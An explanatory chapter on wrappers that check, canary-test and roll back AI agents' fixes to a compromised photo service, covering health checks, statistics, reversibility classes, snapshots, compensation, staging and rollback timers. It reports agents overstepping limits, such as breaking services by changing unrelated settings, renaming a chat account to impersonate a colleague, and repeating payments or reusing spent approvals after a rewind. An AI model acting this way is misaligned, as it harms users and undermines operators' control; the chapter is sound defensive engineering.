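Hacking competitions use a shorter version of this list. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, describe matches in which an automatic checker tests every service once a minute. It has separate codes for a service that nobody can reach, one that only partly works, and one that works but has missing or altered flags. For the photo service, the last code would mean that the site loads normally but some of the photographs are gone.

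### Combining weak checks

Every check misses some faults, so a wrapper runs several and requires all of them to pass, as STRATUS does when it repairs cloud services. Suppose three checks miss a certain kind of fault 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. If their misses were independent, all three would miss it in 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6% of cases.

In practice, checks are rarely independent. The process check and the readiness report both cover the web server program and not thumbnails, so the second adds nothing to the first for this fault. Engineers learn more from one scripted journey than from five more checks of the same program.

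More checks also mean more false alarms. If five checks each fail 2% of the time on a healthy service, and do so independently, at least one will fail after 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%, of harmless changes. The wrapper can repeat a failed check before it counts the failure, but it may then miss an intermittent fault. Repeating makes more sense for a slow page than for a photograph whose fingerprint has changed, because the fingerprint is unlikely to change back.

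### Why the baseline comes first

A health check measures the service at one moment. To find out what a change did, the wrapper also needs the same measurements from before the change, which it can't collect afterward.

Before a change, the wrapper should record the error rate and which checks and alerts are already failing, so that it can look for new failures afterwards. A fixed rule that allows up to 2% of requests to fail would pass a change that raised failures from 0.4% to 1.1%, nearly tripling them. A fixed rule can also reject a good change. If an alert about a full backup disk has been active for a week, a wrapper that requires all alerts to be clear will reject every fix until someone frees space on the disk.

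After a break-in, the baseline may be abnormal. If the attacker has been using the photo servers to mine cryptocurrency, pages were slow before the clean-up and should be faster after it. That improvement could mask a slowdown caused by the fix. To catch this, the wrapper can also use a second baseline from before the attack, taken at the same hour of the same weekday because traffic varies by hour and day.

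### Slow faults and the watch period

Some faults take hours to appear. The photo service stores finished thumbnails, so customers browsing their old albums notice nothing when the script stops, and complaints begin only as people upload new pictures. The upload page might also leave a temporary file behind whenever a thumbnail fails. If these files take up 2 gigabytes an hour and the server has 30 gigabytes free, the disk fills after 15 hours, and every check made in the first 14 hours may pass.

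The wrapper therefore keeps testing for a watch period after the change. Engineers can base the length of this period on the slowest process the change could affect. If a script in the upload folder also prepares a nightly backup, the watch period has to include a night. Measuring trends shortens the wait. If a disk lost almost no free space before the change and now loses 2 gigabytes an hour, that difference is a warning within the first hour or two.

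Watching the service for longer after a change can make a new fault harder to trace, because other people change the servers in the meantime. It can also make it harder to return to the earlier state, because customers have uploaded new data since then.

### The canary release

All the checks so far compare the service with its own past. The wrapper can also use a canary release, in which it applies the change to a small part of the system first and compares that part with the rest over the same period. The time of day, weather and news events are then the same for both parts.

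For the photo service, the wrapper changes server 1 and leaves the other two alone. The load balancer, the program that distributes requests among the servers, sends server 1 about one request in eleven. Suppose that the server refuses requests for the thumbnail script, so that they count as errors. After an hour, the counts are:

| | Requests | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged servers | 20,000 | 80 | 0.4% |
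| Changed server | 2,000 | 22 | 1.1% |

Server 1 looks worse, but error rates vary by chance. A two-proportion z-test measures the gap between the rates against the gap that chance would typically produce. It starts by assuming that the change made no difference, which allows the wrapper to pool both groups into one error rate:

p = (80 + 22) / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 0.00464

The typical size of a chance gap, called the standard error, is then

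SE = √( p(1 − p)(1/20,000 + 1/2,000) ) ≈ 0.00159

and the observed gap, in standard errors, is

z = (0.011 − 0.004) / 0.00159 ≈ 4.4

If the change were harmless, z would exceed 1.64 about once in 20 trials and 4.4 about once in 180,000. The second figure overstates the evidence, because the formula uses an approximation that is poor when errors are few. By an exact calculation, the chance that 22 or more of the 102 errors would fall on server 1 is about 1 in 10,000. That is still strong evidence that something is wrong with server 1, so the wrapper should not go on to servers 2 and 3.

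The canary also limited the damage. At the old error rate, server 1 would have produced about 8 errors, so customers saw roughly 14 extra errors. If all three servers had run the new configuration, there would have been about 154.

### What the test cannot tell

A low z is much weaker evidence than a high one, especially early on. After a tenth of the traffic, there might be 8 errors in 2,000 requests without the change and 2 in 200 on the changed server. The changed server's error rate is more than double, but z is only about 1.2. A server with a true error rate of 1.1% also has an 11% chance (0.989^200) of showing no errors in its first 200 requests. To avoid approving a change for lack of data, the wrapper needs a minimum number of requests, fixed in advance and based on the smallest rise in errors that would matter.

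Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the wrapper tests each five-minute window separately and stops the change if the z-score exceeds 1.64, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. Over an hour it runs 12 tests, so a harmless change has a 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%, chance of failing at least one. Testing the running total reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The usual remedies are to test once at a fixed time or to require a higher z-score at each test. The wrapper must also not stop testing at the first good result, because a faulty change can pass a single test by chance.

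The traffic may also be unrepresentative. At three in the morning, most visitors may be looking at pictures and hardly anyone uploading them, so a canary could pass without receiving any requests for the broken script. The scripted journey helps because it uploads a picture at any hour. The formula also assumes that requests are independent, which they are not. If one customer tries the same upload 15 times, 15 of the 22 errors come from that customer, and z overstates the evidence. Counting affected customers instead of failed requests is a reasonable correction.

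Even a real difference may not be caused by the new configuration. Server 1 has just restarted, so its cache, the store of recently used data, is empty and its pages load more slowly. Restarting one of the unchanged servers too makes the comparison fairer. The comparison can also miss a problem. If the changed server overloads the database that all three share, errors rise on all of them and z stays low, so the wrapper also has to compare the whole service with its baseline.

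Security fixes can make a working service appear to fail. Once the web shell is gone, the attacker's attempts to use it return "not found", and these responses would be included in a simple error count as if the fix had broken something. The wrapper can exclude requests for the shell's exact address. It should still count all other refusals, because a fix that rejects valid photographs also produces them.

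A canary also takes time, and during the hour-long comparison the attacker can still exploit the upload page on servers 2 and 3. Engineers closing a security hole under attack have good reason to skip the gradual rollout, but an outage in December 2025 shows the risk of doing so.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. In early December 2025, it was protecting customers against a critical vulnerability in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building web pages. Cloudflare (2025) describes two changes that followed.

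The network holds the body of each request in memory for inspection, and the first change increased that memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. As engineers gradually released the change, they noticed that an internal testing tool did not support the larger size. Customers' traffic did not depend on the tool, so they switched it off with a second change, which they sent through a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds.

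In an older version of Cloudflare's software, switching off the tool triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. During the 25-minute outage, affected sites, which accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic, answered nearly every request with an error code. The change began at 08:47 and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, and engineers reversed the change at 09:11. The alerts were quick, but they fired too late to limit the change to part of the network.

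Cloudflare's outage was caused by the change that seemed harmless. Its engineers were following an established procedure and had used the same off switch many times, though never on this type of rule. A wrapper that uses a canary only for changes that look risky would also have skipped it here, because deciding that a change is low-risk relies on the same judgement that the canary is supposed to test.

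Some test addresses on the affected sites kept responding normally, so a health check that requested one of them would have passed throughout. The error affected only sites that ran on the older software and used a particular set of rules, so a canary on servers with the newer software would not have detected it, however many requests it handled. The canary sample therefore has to include each version and configuration in use.

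Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on 18 November, also after a security-related change that went to its entire network at once. It then planned new safeguards, but had not finished installing them. They include health validation and quick rollback for configuration data, similar to what Cloudflare already had for new software. The account mentions no AI agent. An agent that proposes fixes in minutes would make such changes more frequent, which is a reason to build gradual rollout into the wrapper so that nobody in a hurry can bypass it.

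### How often do agents' fixes leave the service working?

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) measured this in 23 matches (46 team deployments) on Hack The Box, a training platform for security specialists. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other team's. Each team had an attacking agent and a defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The platform tested the services throughout and awarded up to 200 points for availability.

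| Result | Deployments | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent patched at least one weakness | 25 of 46 | 54.3% | 40–68% |
| It also kept full availability | 11 of 46 | 23.9% | 14–38% |
| The opponent also never got in | 7 of 46 | 15.2% | 8–28% |

When any patch counted as a success, defenders did clearly better than attackers, who got into the opposing machine in 28.3% of deployments. The difference was no longer statistically significant when a patch counted only if services stayed fully available. The defending agents were told to keep services running, back up files before changing them and beware of the platform's checks, but more than half of those that patched something still lost availability points.

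Patches did not cause all of the lost availability. In the match results, 14 of the 25 deployments with a patch lost availability, but so did 7 of the 21 without one. The z-test from the canary example gives about 1.5 for that difference, which is too small to establish that patching made an outage more likely. Balassone and colleagues observed defending agents losing points because they changed settings unrelated to the weakness, such as those for remote login. In one match, both teams lost nearly all their availability points although neither had patched anything.

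The measure is also strict, because a patch that broke the service for a minute counts as a failure even if the agent then repaired it, while a wrapper might accept a brief interruption. The figure for patching, however, comes from the researchers' reading of the agents' logs, and some of those patches might have failed against further attacks, as some repairs did in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026). The last row of the table slightly overstates the defenders' success, since it includes matches in which the attacking agent failed to find a way in.

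Newer models have played similar matches, but the measurements were less informative. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran 20-minute matches with models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their published timelines, from matches involving GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, show that services often became degraded or unreachable. They don't report how often an agent patched a weakness and kept the service fully available. The 2026 experiments with Claude Opus 4.6 did not score availability. Sonnet 4 is now well behind the best models, so 23.9% is not a reliable estimate of the current failure rate. It is better evidence that a count of patches can be misleading. All three studies come from Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software they tested.

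The scoring rule affects what counts as success. Hack The Box adds its points for attack and availability together, and in one of the 23 matches the winning team had only 50 of its 200 availability points, because it had captured both of its opponent's flags. The Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2016 for fully automatic systems, multiplied instead:

score = availability × security × evaluation

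Availability measured, from 0 to 1, how well a program still did its job. Security was 2 if no rival had broken into the program and 1 if one had, and evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the number of rivals a team broke into. The three scores were multiplied, so a patched program that no longer worked scored zero, however secure it was. A patch that stopped every attack doubled the security score, but it raised the total only if the program kept more than half of its availability.

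Few businesses would accept a fix that made nearly half of all requests fail, so a wrapper for the photo service needs a stricter availability requirement. It should also report the security and health results separately, because a fix that closes the weakness but breaks thumbnails calls for a different decision than one that keeps the site working but still lets the attacker in.

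## How is a change undone, and which changes cannot be?

Suppose server 1 stops making thumbnails during the canary release, and the wrapper has to restore the server to its previous state. The wrapper can only use what it recorded before the change. If it saved the old configuration file, it can write the file back in seconds, but if the plan deleted the web shell and nobody kept a copy, no later command can recreate it.

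*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever performs the undo already has the right to write that state back, and nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it. A log that contains the old value of a setting meets the first condition, but it doesn't help a wrapper that has no permission to change the setting.

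### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes. Actions that change nothing outside the agent, such as reading a log, never need to be undone. Among the rest, an action a is reversible if some other action a⁻¹ cancels it exactly:

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id

Here "id" means that the pair together changes nothing. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action can bring about an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost would be prohibitive. For the photo service, actions that do change something might be classed like this:

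| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disable script execution after saving the old configuration | Reversible | The wrapper can write the old file back |
| Move the web shell to quarantine | Reversible | The file still exists, and the wrapper knows where it was |
| Restart a server while customers are uploading | Compensable | The interrupted uploads are lost, but customers can send the pictures again |
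| Charge a customer twice | Compensable | The company can refund the second payment |
| Delete the web shell without a copy | Irreversible | Nothing remains to restore |
| Email customers that their pictures have leaked | Irreversible | A correction does not make anyone forget the first message |

Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, adding one for changes that are hard to undo, for example because the repair needs a person or an outside process.

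Whether a change can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the action. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a simple input box was restored in the Chromium and Firefox set-ups they tested but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. A wrapper that classified "close tab" by name alone would therefore be wrong in some of these cases.

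People also disagree about how hard an action is to undo. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 tools that change something, they rated 115 as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 others as harder to undo than the draft had. Systems such as Sentinel-RL, which may take only reversible actions on their own, need someone to decide beforehand which actions are reversible.

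### Snapshots

A snapshot is a copy of a folder, disk or database at one moment. The wrapper takes a snapshot before the change and restores it to undo the change. Restoring a snapshot requires no record of what the change did, so it can also remove effects that nobody foresaw.

Restoring a snapshot also erases every legitimate change made since it was taken. If customers upload 600 photographs an hour and the wrapper restores the whole server from a three-hour-old snapshot, 1,800 photographs disappear. Photographs that customers deleted in those three hours come back, which may be worse.

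Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file after a second writer had changed the same file:

- Restoring the whole file erased the second writer's work every time.
- A guarded restore, which writes the old file back only if nobody has touched it since, left the file alone. This kept the second writer's work, but also the agent's mistake.
- A three-way merge compares the original, the agent's version and the current version. It removed only the agent's edit when the two had changed different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file for somebody else to sort out.

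Each combination ran on only four small files, and the writers took turns, so the tests don't cover edits made during the restore itself.

The photo-service wrapper can avoid most of this problem by copying only the configuration files, but a snapshot that narrow cannot undo changes to anything else. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured this limitation with Git, whose restore command returns tracked files to an earlier version. In 15 trials with five scripted agent failures, the command left a median of 73 differences, largely because Git had never tracked the files that the failed step created. The task could not continue correctly after any of the restores. A more thorough clean-up removed the extra files but did not restore changed file permissions.

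Undoing a change that affects several systems requires snapshots from the same logical point. If the wrapper restores a folder of photographs to its state at 10:00 and the database that lists them to its state at 10:05, the database will list any photographs added between those times, even though they are no longer in the folder.

#### Undo for operators

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, found a way to restore a snapshot without losing the work done since. They built it for an email server. A program in front of the server recorded users' requests, and recovery had three steps:

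1. **Rewind.** The system restores a snapshot from before the damage.
2. **Repair.** The operator corrects the fault, with no limit on what may be changed.
3. **Replay.** The system repeats the recorded requests on the repaired server.

The log records what users wanted, not what the faulty server did with it, so the replay delivers a message that a badly configured spam filter discarded. On the photo service, the wrapper would restore the snapshot, correct the configuration and repeat the customers' uploads. Someone would first have to remove the attacker's upload from the log, which the design allows.

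Replay can alter things that users have already seen. A corrected filter might remove a message that somebody read yesterday, so the system leaves a note in the mailbox explaining the change. Replay also requires engineers to define every type of request. The email version had 13 types, and its email-specific code took about two months of one person's work. Anything that reached the server by a route the log didn't cover is still lost.

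### A stack of inverse actions

The wrapper can also reverse each action separately. Before it acts, it writes down a second action that would cancel the first and puts this on top of a stack. To undo a plan of n actions, it works down from the top:

undo = a₁⁻¹ ∘ a₂⁻¹ ∘ … ∘ aₙ⁻¹

The formula reads from right to left, so the inverse of the last action runs first. *POLAR* (2026) reports that STRATUS keeps a stack that works this way.

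The table shows the stack for server 1 after the photo-service plan has run there, with the newest entry at the top. The wrapper has already copied the shell to the evidence store, but that step needs no entry because it changed nothing on the server.

| | Action | Recorded beforehand | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Return server 1 to the load balancer | That it was out of service | Take server 1 out |
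| 4 | Restart the web server | Which programs were running | None |
| 3 | Move `beach-0417.php` to quarantine | Its path, fingerprint, owner and permissions | Move it back with the same owner and permissions |
| 2 | Disable script execution | The full text of configuration 41 | Write that text back and load it, if the current version is still 42 |
| 1 | Take server 1 out of the load balancer | Its share of the traffic | Return it with that share |

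When the wrapper runs the inverses in reverse order, it takes server 1 out of service first, restores the configuration, and then returns the server to service, so no customer reaches a half-restored server. In the original order, it would change the configuration while customers were using the server and finish by taking a working server out of service.

The restart has no inverse. The web server reads its configuration when it starts, so writing the old file back would not affect the running server. The inverse in entry 2 therefore also loads the file.

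A strict stack would put the web shell back before it repaired the thumbnails, because entry 3 lies above entry 2. But these two actions do not depend on each other, so the wrapper could restore the configuration and leave the shell in quarantine. Engineers have to record which actions are independent. Brown and Patterson's system has a similar test, which asks whether two requests give the same result in either order. (Restoring the configuration also lets scripts run in the folder again. Whether the wrapper should do that is a question for the next section.)

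The wrapper must save each entry before it acts, because if it crashed after acting but before saving, the change would have no recorded inverse. After a crash, the top entry may therefore describe an action that never ran, so each inverse has to check the current state. For example, the wrapper moves the shell back only if it finds the file in quarantine.

Undoing changes from a stack loses less than restoring a snapshot, but an inverse can still destroy later work. The obvious inverse of creating a database table is deleting it. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, somebody had added a row to the new table before the deletion, which removed that row too. The database then matched its original state, so a comparison with that state would have found nothing wrong. The condition in entry 2 prevents the same mistake on the photo service, because the wrapper will not overwrite a configuration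 that a colleague has since changed.

Inverses can also be incomplete. Git's documented command for undoing a commit (a saved set of changes) worked in the ordinary case, but when the commit completed a merge, it restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge had been in progress. Engineers therefore need to test each inverse on a replica, from more than one starting state.

### Returning to a declared state

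Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software on groups of machines. Engineers declare the state they want, such as three copies of the photo application with configuration 41, and control programs change the system until it matches. To undo a change, the wrapper resubmits the earlier declaration. It doesn't need a list of past actions, because the control programs work out the steps, even if the failed change stopped halfway.

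The wrapper has to keep every version of the declaration and the exact versions of the software it names. A declaration that asks for the "latest" version of a program may start different software a month later.

This method doesn't restore anything outside the declaration. If a new version of the application has converted the database to a new format, returning to the old version doesn't convert it back, and the old version may be unable to read it. Kubernetes usually replaces running copies of a program instead of editing them, so files that exist only inside a copy disappear, including a web shell and any evidence stored with it.

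The wrapper also has to make its own changes through the declaration. If it directly changes a setting that the declaration covers, the control programs may reverse the change a few minutes later.

### Compensation

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) introduced compensation for database transactions that ran so long they held up shorter ones. A saga splits the long transaction into a series of short ones, and other work can run between them. The database guarantees that either the whole series finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran. The drawback is that other users can see and act on intermediate results before anyone knows whether the saga will finish.

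To compensate for an action, the wrapper needs details that only exist once the action has run, such as a payment's reference number. Before the action runs, the wrapper should record which other action would compensate for it, how much that compensation may cost and when the option expires. If a payment provider accepts refunds for 30 days, for example, the wrapper can compensate for a payment only within that period.

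Compensation never fully restores the original state. Cancelling a flight usually incurs a fee, and a refund doesn't return the days a customer spent without the money. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensable only if the cost is limited and known and the remaining difference is acceptable. Having a refund command doesn't show that an action meets either condition.

WSO2's *Can We Use Log-Based Recovery to Achieve Dependable Agent Executions?* describes RAC, software that adds compensation to existing agents. RAC logs every action. After a failure, it retries, then looks for an alternative, and if both fail, it runs the compensations in reverse order. The compensations can come from a configuration file, the tools' own descriptions or a language model. Engineers who want to test every compensation in advance should have their wrapper use only those in the configuration file.

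RAC handled 8 of 9 runs correctly on three new problems, some with errors that the instructions had not mentioned. An ordinary agent handled 3, and SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans its compensations in advance, handled 4. Nine runs are very few, and WSO2 was testing its own software. RAC also starts compensation only when it detects a failure, so it would not undo a booking for a valid but unsuitable trip, which produces no error.

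### Staging

Staging avoids the need for an undo by delaying the effect. The agent's outward actions, such as emails and payments, wait in a buffer until the checks have passed. If a check fails, the wrapper empties the buffer and nothing is sent. Brown and Patterson's email server used a limited form of staging. When it could not deliver a message, it waited, typically for four hours, before sending the final failure notice, which gave the operator time to fix the configuration.

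*Cordon* applies staging to whole tasks. It divides an agent's actions into two groups:

- **Local changes** go into a shadow state, a separate view of the files. The agent sees its own edits there, but the real files stay as they were.
- **Outward actions** go into an "effect outbox". Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results it was based on, the approval it has, a key that prevents double sending and whether it has been sent.

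At the end, *Cordon* checks everything together, which can reveal a problem that no single step shows. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message may contain the key. If the checks pass, *Cordon* copies the local changes to the real files and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

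Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that each contained a risky action. Without protection, the agent completed all 45 actions. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 and detected another 5 only afterwards, while *Cordon* stopped all 45. But Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that *Cordon* checks for, so this result is weak evidence of how well it handles other risks. Agents did about as well with *Cordon* as without it on harmless tasks from two standard benchmarks.

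Discarding staged work took a median of 4.17 milliseconds and left no differences. Preparing the work takes longer, because *Cordon* copies the working folder before it runs a command. Copying is practical for a code project but not for millions of photographs. When a person approved the risky actions, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, address a different problem, in which an approved action does more than anyone approved. For example, a database update might also trigger a notification. Their software collects the lasting changes and compares them with the approval before committing them. In tests on 206 business tasks, it allowed every correct run and blocked every incorrect commit.

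Both systems cover only effects that pass through them, so neither can hold back emails that an outside tool sends itself. A staged request also gets no reply, so a plan that needs a booking number for its next step has to wait. Some actions lose their value if they are delayed. The photo service can hold an email to customers until the tests have passed, but it can't wait to block an attacker who is copying files.

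### Making irreversible actions reversible

The photo-service wrapper moves the shell to quarantine instead of deleting it, so the action can be undone. The quarantine folder must be outside every folder the web server can reach, and no program may run files from it. Before removing the original, the wrapper checks that the quarantined copy has the right fingerprint.

An overwrite becomes reversible if the wrapper saves the old content first. Waghmare and Sufi require the saved copy to be confirmed before the overwrite runs. If the copy fails, the overwrite counts as irreversible again, and in their tests the software withheld it.

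A delay also works. Railway, for example, now waits 48 hours before it deletes a volume. To undo a database update, the wrapper needs either the old values or a transaction that is still open. One database tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested made every update permanent before it returned an answer, so a later rollback command could not undo it.

These conversions work only until the saved copies are deleted, so the copies should last at least as long as the watch period. Keeping a copy is also unsuitable when the purpose is to destroy something. If a customer asks the photo service to erase a picture, the service has not done so while a copy remains in quarantine. A wrapper can hold an email back, but once people have read it, no saved copy can reverse the disclosure.

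### Why backups need separate credentials

In the PocketOS case, the ordinary backups disappeared with the database because they were on the same volume. A copy on another disk would not have been much safer if the same token could delete it. An agent that makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions can use every permission it has, so backups must be out of reach of any credential the agent holds or might find.

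The wrapper's working credential should not be able to delete backups either, or a bug in the wrapper could destroy them. Some storage services can lock new backups so that even the account that wrote them cannot change or delete them before a set date. The wrapper should also restore a backup on a replica from time to time, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

The records needed for an undo require the same protection. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue that approvals and the audit log belong in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. One reason they give is that a rollback cuts off part of the session's history. If the photo-service wrapper kept its stack on server 1, restoring an old snapshot of that server would erase the entries added since the snapshot.

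### Why stopping or rewinding the agent is not enough

Many agent programs let a user stop the agent or return its conversation to an earlier point. Neither changes anything outside the agent. *Revisable by Design* distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always truncate, from the state of the world, which may be only partly recoverable. If a user stops the agent just after the wrapper takes server 1 out of the load balancer, server 1 stays out, so the wrapper has to finish or reverse the plan without the agent.

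*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then waited until the run ended. Rewinding the conversation would have removed the mistake from the agent's context but would not have restored the account's name.

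In one study of 95 failed runs, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A language model classified the runs. Most were question-answering tasks, so the shares may differ for agents that manage servers.

The wrapper can also make the opposite mistake of restoring the server but leaving the agent's memory unchanged. The agent may then continue to plan as if script execution were disabled, so the wrapper should report every rollback to it. Removing the cancelled steps from the conversation may not be enough, because the computer that runs the model can keep stored calculations from them. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which these stored calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

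#### Repeated requests after a restore

A rewound agent may also repeat an action that has already taken effect. Suppose an agent credits a customer with $20 and then crashes. Its software restores the conversation to a point just before the credit, and the agent, with no record of it, sends the request again. Conventional software would resend an identical request, which the payment service would recognise as a repeat. A language model writes the request again and may give it a different reference number, in which case the service treats it as a new payment.

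In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) reproduced this with a simulated bank. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a restore did. The agent made up a new reference for each request, so a mismatch was to be expected, and the trials used only one model. The researchers also found reports of repeated actions or similar faults for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

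Permissions can come back in the same way. If an agent uses a single-use approval and then returns to a point before it was used, the agent holds the approval again. A simulated server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it a second time in both trials, but a server that kept a list of used approvals refused it.

*ACRFence* proposes a log of irreversible actions, kept outside the agent. After a restore, the software compares each new request with the log:

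- If the request means the same as an earlier one, the agent receives the recorded answer and nothing runs again.
- If it differs in substance, for example in the recipient, the software blocks it until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the task.
- If it would reuse a spent approval, the software informs the agent before the request goes out.

Zheng and colleagues have not built this system. They plan to use a language model to judge whether two requests mean the same thing, and they acknowledge that it could make mistakes or be deceived.

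Typed actions make the comparison easier. The photo-service wrapper can compare the action, customer and amount directly, and it can create the reference number itself. Huk's idempotency key would also work, but only if the decision's identifier survives the restore, because a new identifier would change the key. Some actions are safe to repeat without these protections. A second request to quarantine the shell does nothing, because the file is no longer in the upload folder.

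### State footprints

All these methods become harder when several agents work at once, because others may have built on a change before the wrapper reverses it. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) propose recording each task's footprint, which is everything it reads and writes. This covers the agent's own files, the program that coordinates the agents, and outside systems such as databases. If task A wrote a file and task B read it, undoing A means B's result may no longer be valid, while tasks that never used the file can continue. On the photo service, the footprint would show whether another agent had already copied the new configuration to a fourth server.

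Mraz and colleagues measured the effects of missing records but did not test undoing changes. They gave teams of agents four programming tasks and averaged five runs of each arrangement. In the task that removed an outdated option from a program, agents working one after another made no errors. Running the agents in parallel, with only the planned task order enforced, took about 40% less time, but some agents overwrote each other's files or relied on code that others had removed. After the planner saw the failed plan and added the missing dependencies, the parallel version succeeded and was 1.23 times as fast as the sequential one. The planner needed that failure to find the dependencies, whereas a footprint system would have to detect them during the work.

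The methods for reversing changes are still proposals. Every task would carry a transaction identifier into each system it used, so that the coordinating program could find all the task's writes. The program would restore a snapshot where a system keeps versions and run a compensating action where it doesn't, keeping a list of the compensating actions still to be run. Outside services would accept tentative writes, which take effect only once the task confirms them. Tentative writes depend on companies that the wrapper's owner doesn't control. If the photo service's payment provider doesn't offer tentative payments, the wrapper can only delay a payment or refund it.

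## What triggers a rollback, and when is rolling back the wrong move?

Reloading configuration 41 would restore the thumbnails on server 1, but it would also reopen the upload folder to scripts, which is how the attacker got in. The wrapper therefore has to detect that a change has gone wrong and then check whether the earlier state is better.

### Tests and thresholds

A failed test is the simplest trigger. If a stored photograph no longer matches its fingerprint after a change, the wrapper stops the plan and immediately undoes its changes, because waiting would only give the damage time to spread.

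Error rates and loading times fluctuate, so a wrapper usually acts on them only after they have stayed beyond a threshold for a set time. Suppose a healthy photo server has an error rate above 1% in one minute out of 20. If a single such minute triggered a rollback, there would be about 72 false alarms a day. Requiring five in a row would reduce that to about one in six years, if each minute is independent of the last, but customers would put up with a real fault for four more minutes. The six-year estimate is optimistic because bad minutes can cluster. For example, a nightly backup might slow the server for ten minutes.

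A rule that requires five bad minutes in a row can miss a fault that comes and goes, such as uploads failing every other minute. A rule that triggers on any three bad minutes out of six would catch this fault but cause more false alarms.

The threshold also determines which faults the wrapper misses. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes robots that return to an earlier version of a skill when performance falls more than 15% below the median of the last three readings. In tests with three injected faults per run, this rule caused an average of 2.2 rollbacks, none of them false. But a mild disturbance lowered performance by at most 13.6%, so it never triggered a rollback. In two of four runs, a stronger disturbance caused a drop so close to 15% that chance could decide whether the robot rolled back.

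The agent can also ask for a rollback. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent that thinks its approach is failing calls a tool to request one and gives a reason. The tool can't change anything itself, so the software around the agent still controls the rollback. These requests are a useful additional trigger, but an agent that wrongly believes its repair worked won't make one.

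### The timer that reverses unconfirmed changes

Some mistakes prevent the wrapper from sending a rollback command. For example, if a new firewall rule cuts server 2 off from the network, the wrapper can no longer reach it. Network equipment handles this with a rollback timer on the device itself.

On a Juniper router, an engineer edits a draft configuration and then commits it to make it active. The command `commit confirmed` makes it active provisionally. According to Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, the device returns to the previous configuration after 600 seconds by default unless somebody confirms the new one. If the new configuration locks the engineer out, they can't confirm it, so the device reverts and restores their access. The waiting period can be set from 1 to 65,535 minutes, or up to about 45 days (Juniper Networks,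 2022).

A program can confirm the change. Juniper Networks documents this for its management platform, Junos Space, where software checks the device after the change. If the check returns "true", the platform confirms the change, and if it returns "false", the device rolls back. If the check returns nothing before the time runs out, the platform records a failure. An execution wrapper can do the same with its own health checks.

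The timer rolls back even a good change if nobody confirms it. In *junos config commit question*, DeLong (2022) answers a network engineer who complained that the terminal beeped only after the device had discarded his changes. DeLong explains that the changes are easy to recover because the device stores both the provisional configuration and the rollback as full commits.

A timer rolls back an unconfirmed change regardless of why somebody made it. In a demonstration by the training site Rayka, an engineer removes SSH, a service for remote login, and deliberately doesn't confirm the change. After a minute, the device restores SSH. If the engineer had removed SSH to shut out an attacker, the rollback would have let the attacker back in.

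For the photo service, a rollback timer suits the firewall change on server 2 but not the security fix. If the wrapper crashed, the timer would undo the fix and reopen the upload folder to scripts. A timer on that fix should instead leave the service in a safe state, such as with the upload page offline. The same caution applies to Tallam's governance design, where a decision the software has postponed may time out into a rollback.

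### Blaming the wrong change, and switching back and forth

A trigger can fire because of a fault unrelated to the change. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran agents on live test systems while software injected about sixty faults in an hour. In the three applications, 39%, 76% and 47% of alerts were compatible with more than one active fault. The test averaged about six simultaneous faults, deliberately more than in a normal hour in production. But a single unrelated fault can make a wrapper reverse a good repair. A canary release reduces this risk when the unrelated fault affects changed and unchanged servers alike.

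Rollbacks can also repeat. On the photo service, the wrapper disables script execution, thumbnails fail, and the wrapper restores the old configuration. The exploit test then succeeds again, so the agent again proposes disabling script execution. Each round restarts a server and gives the attacker another chance.

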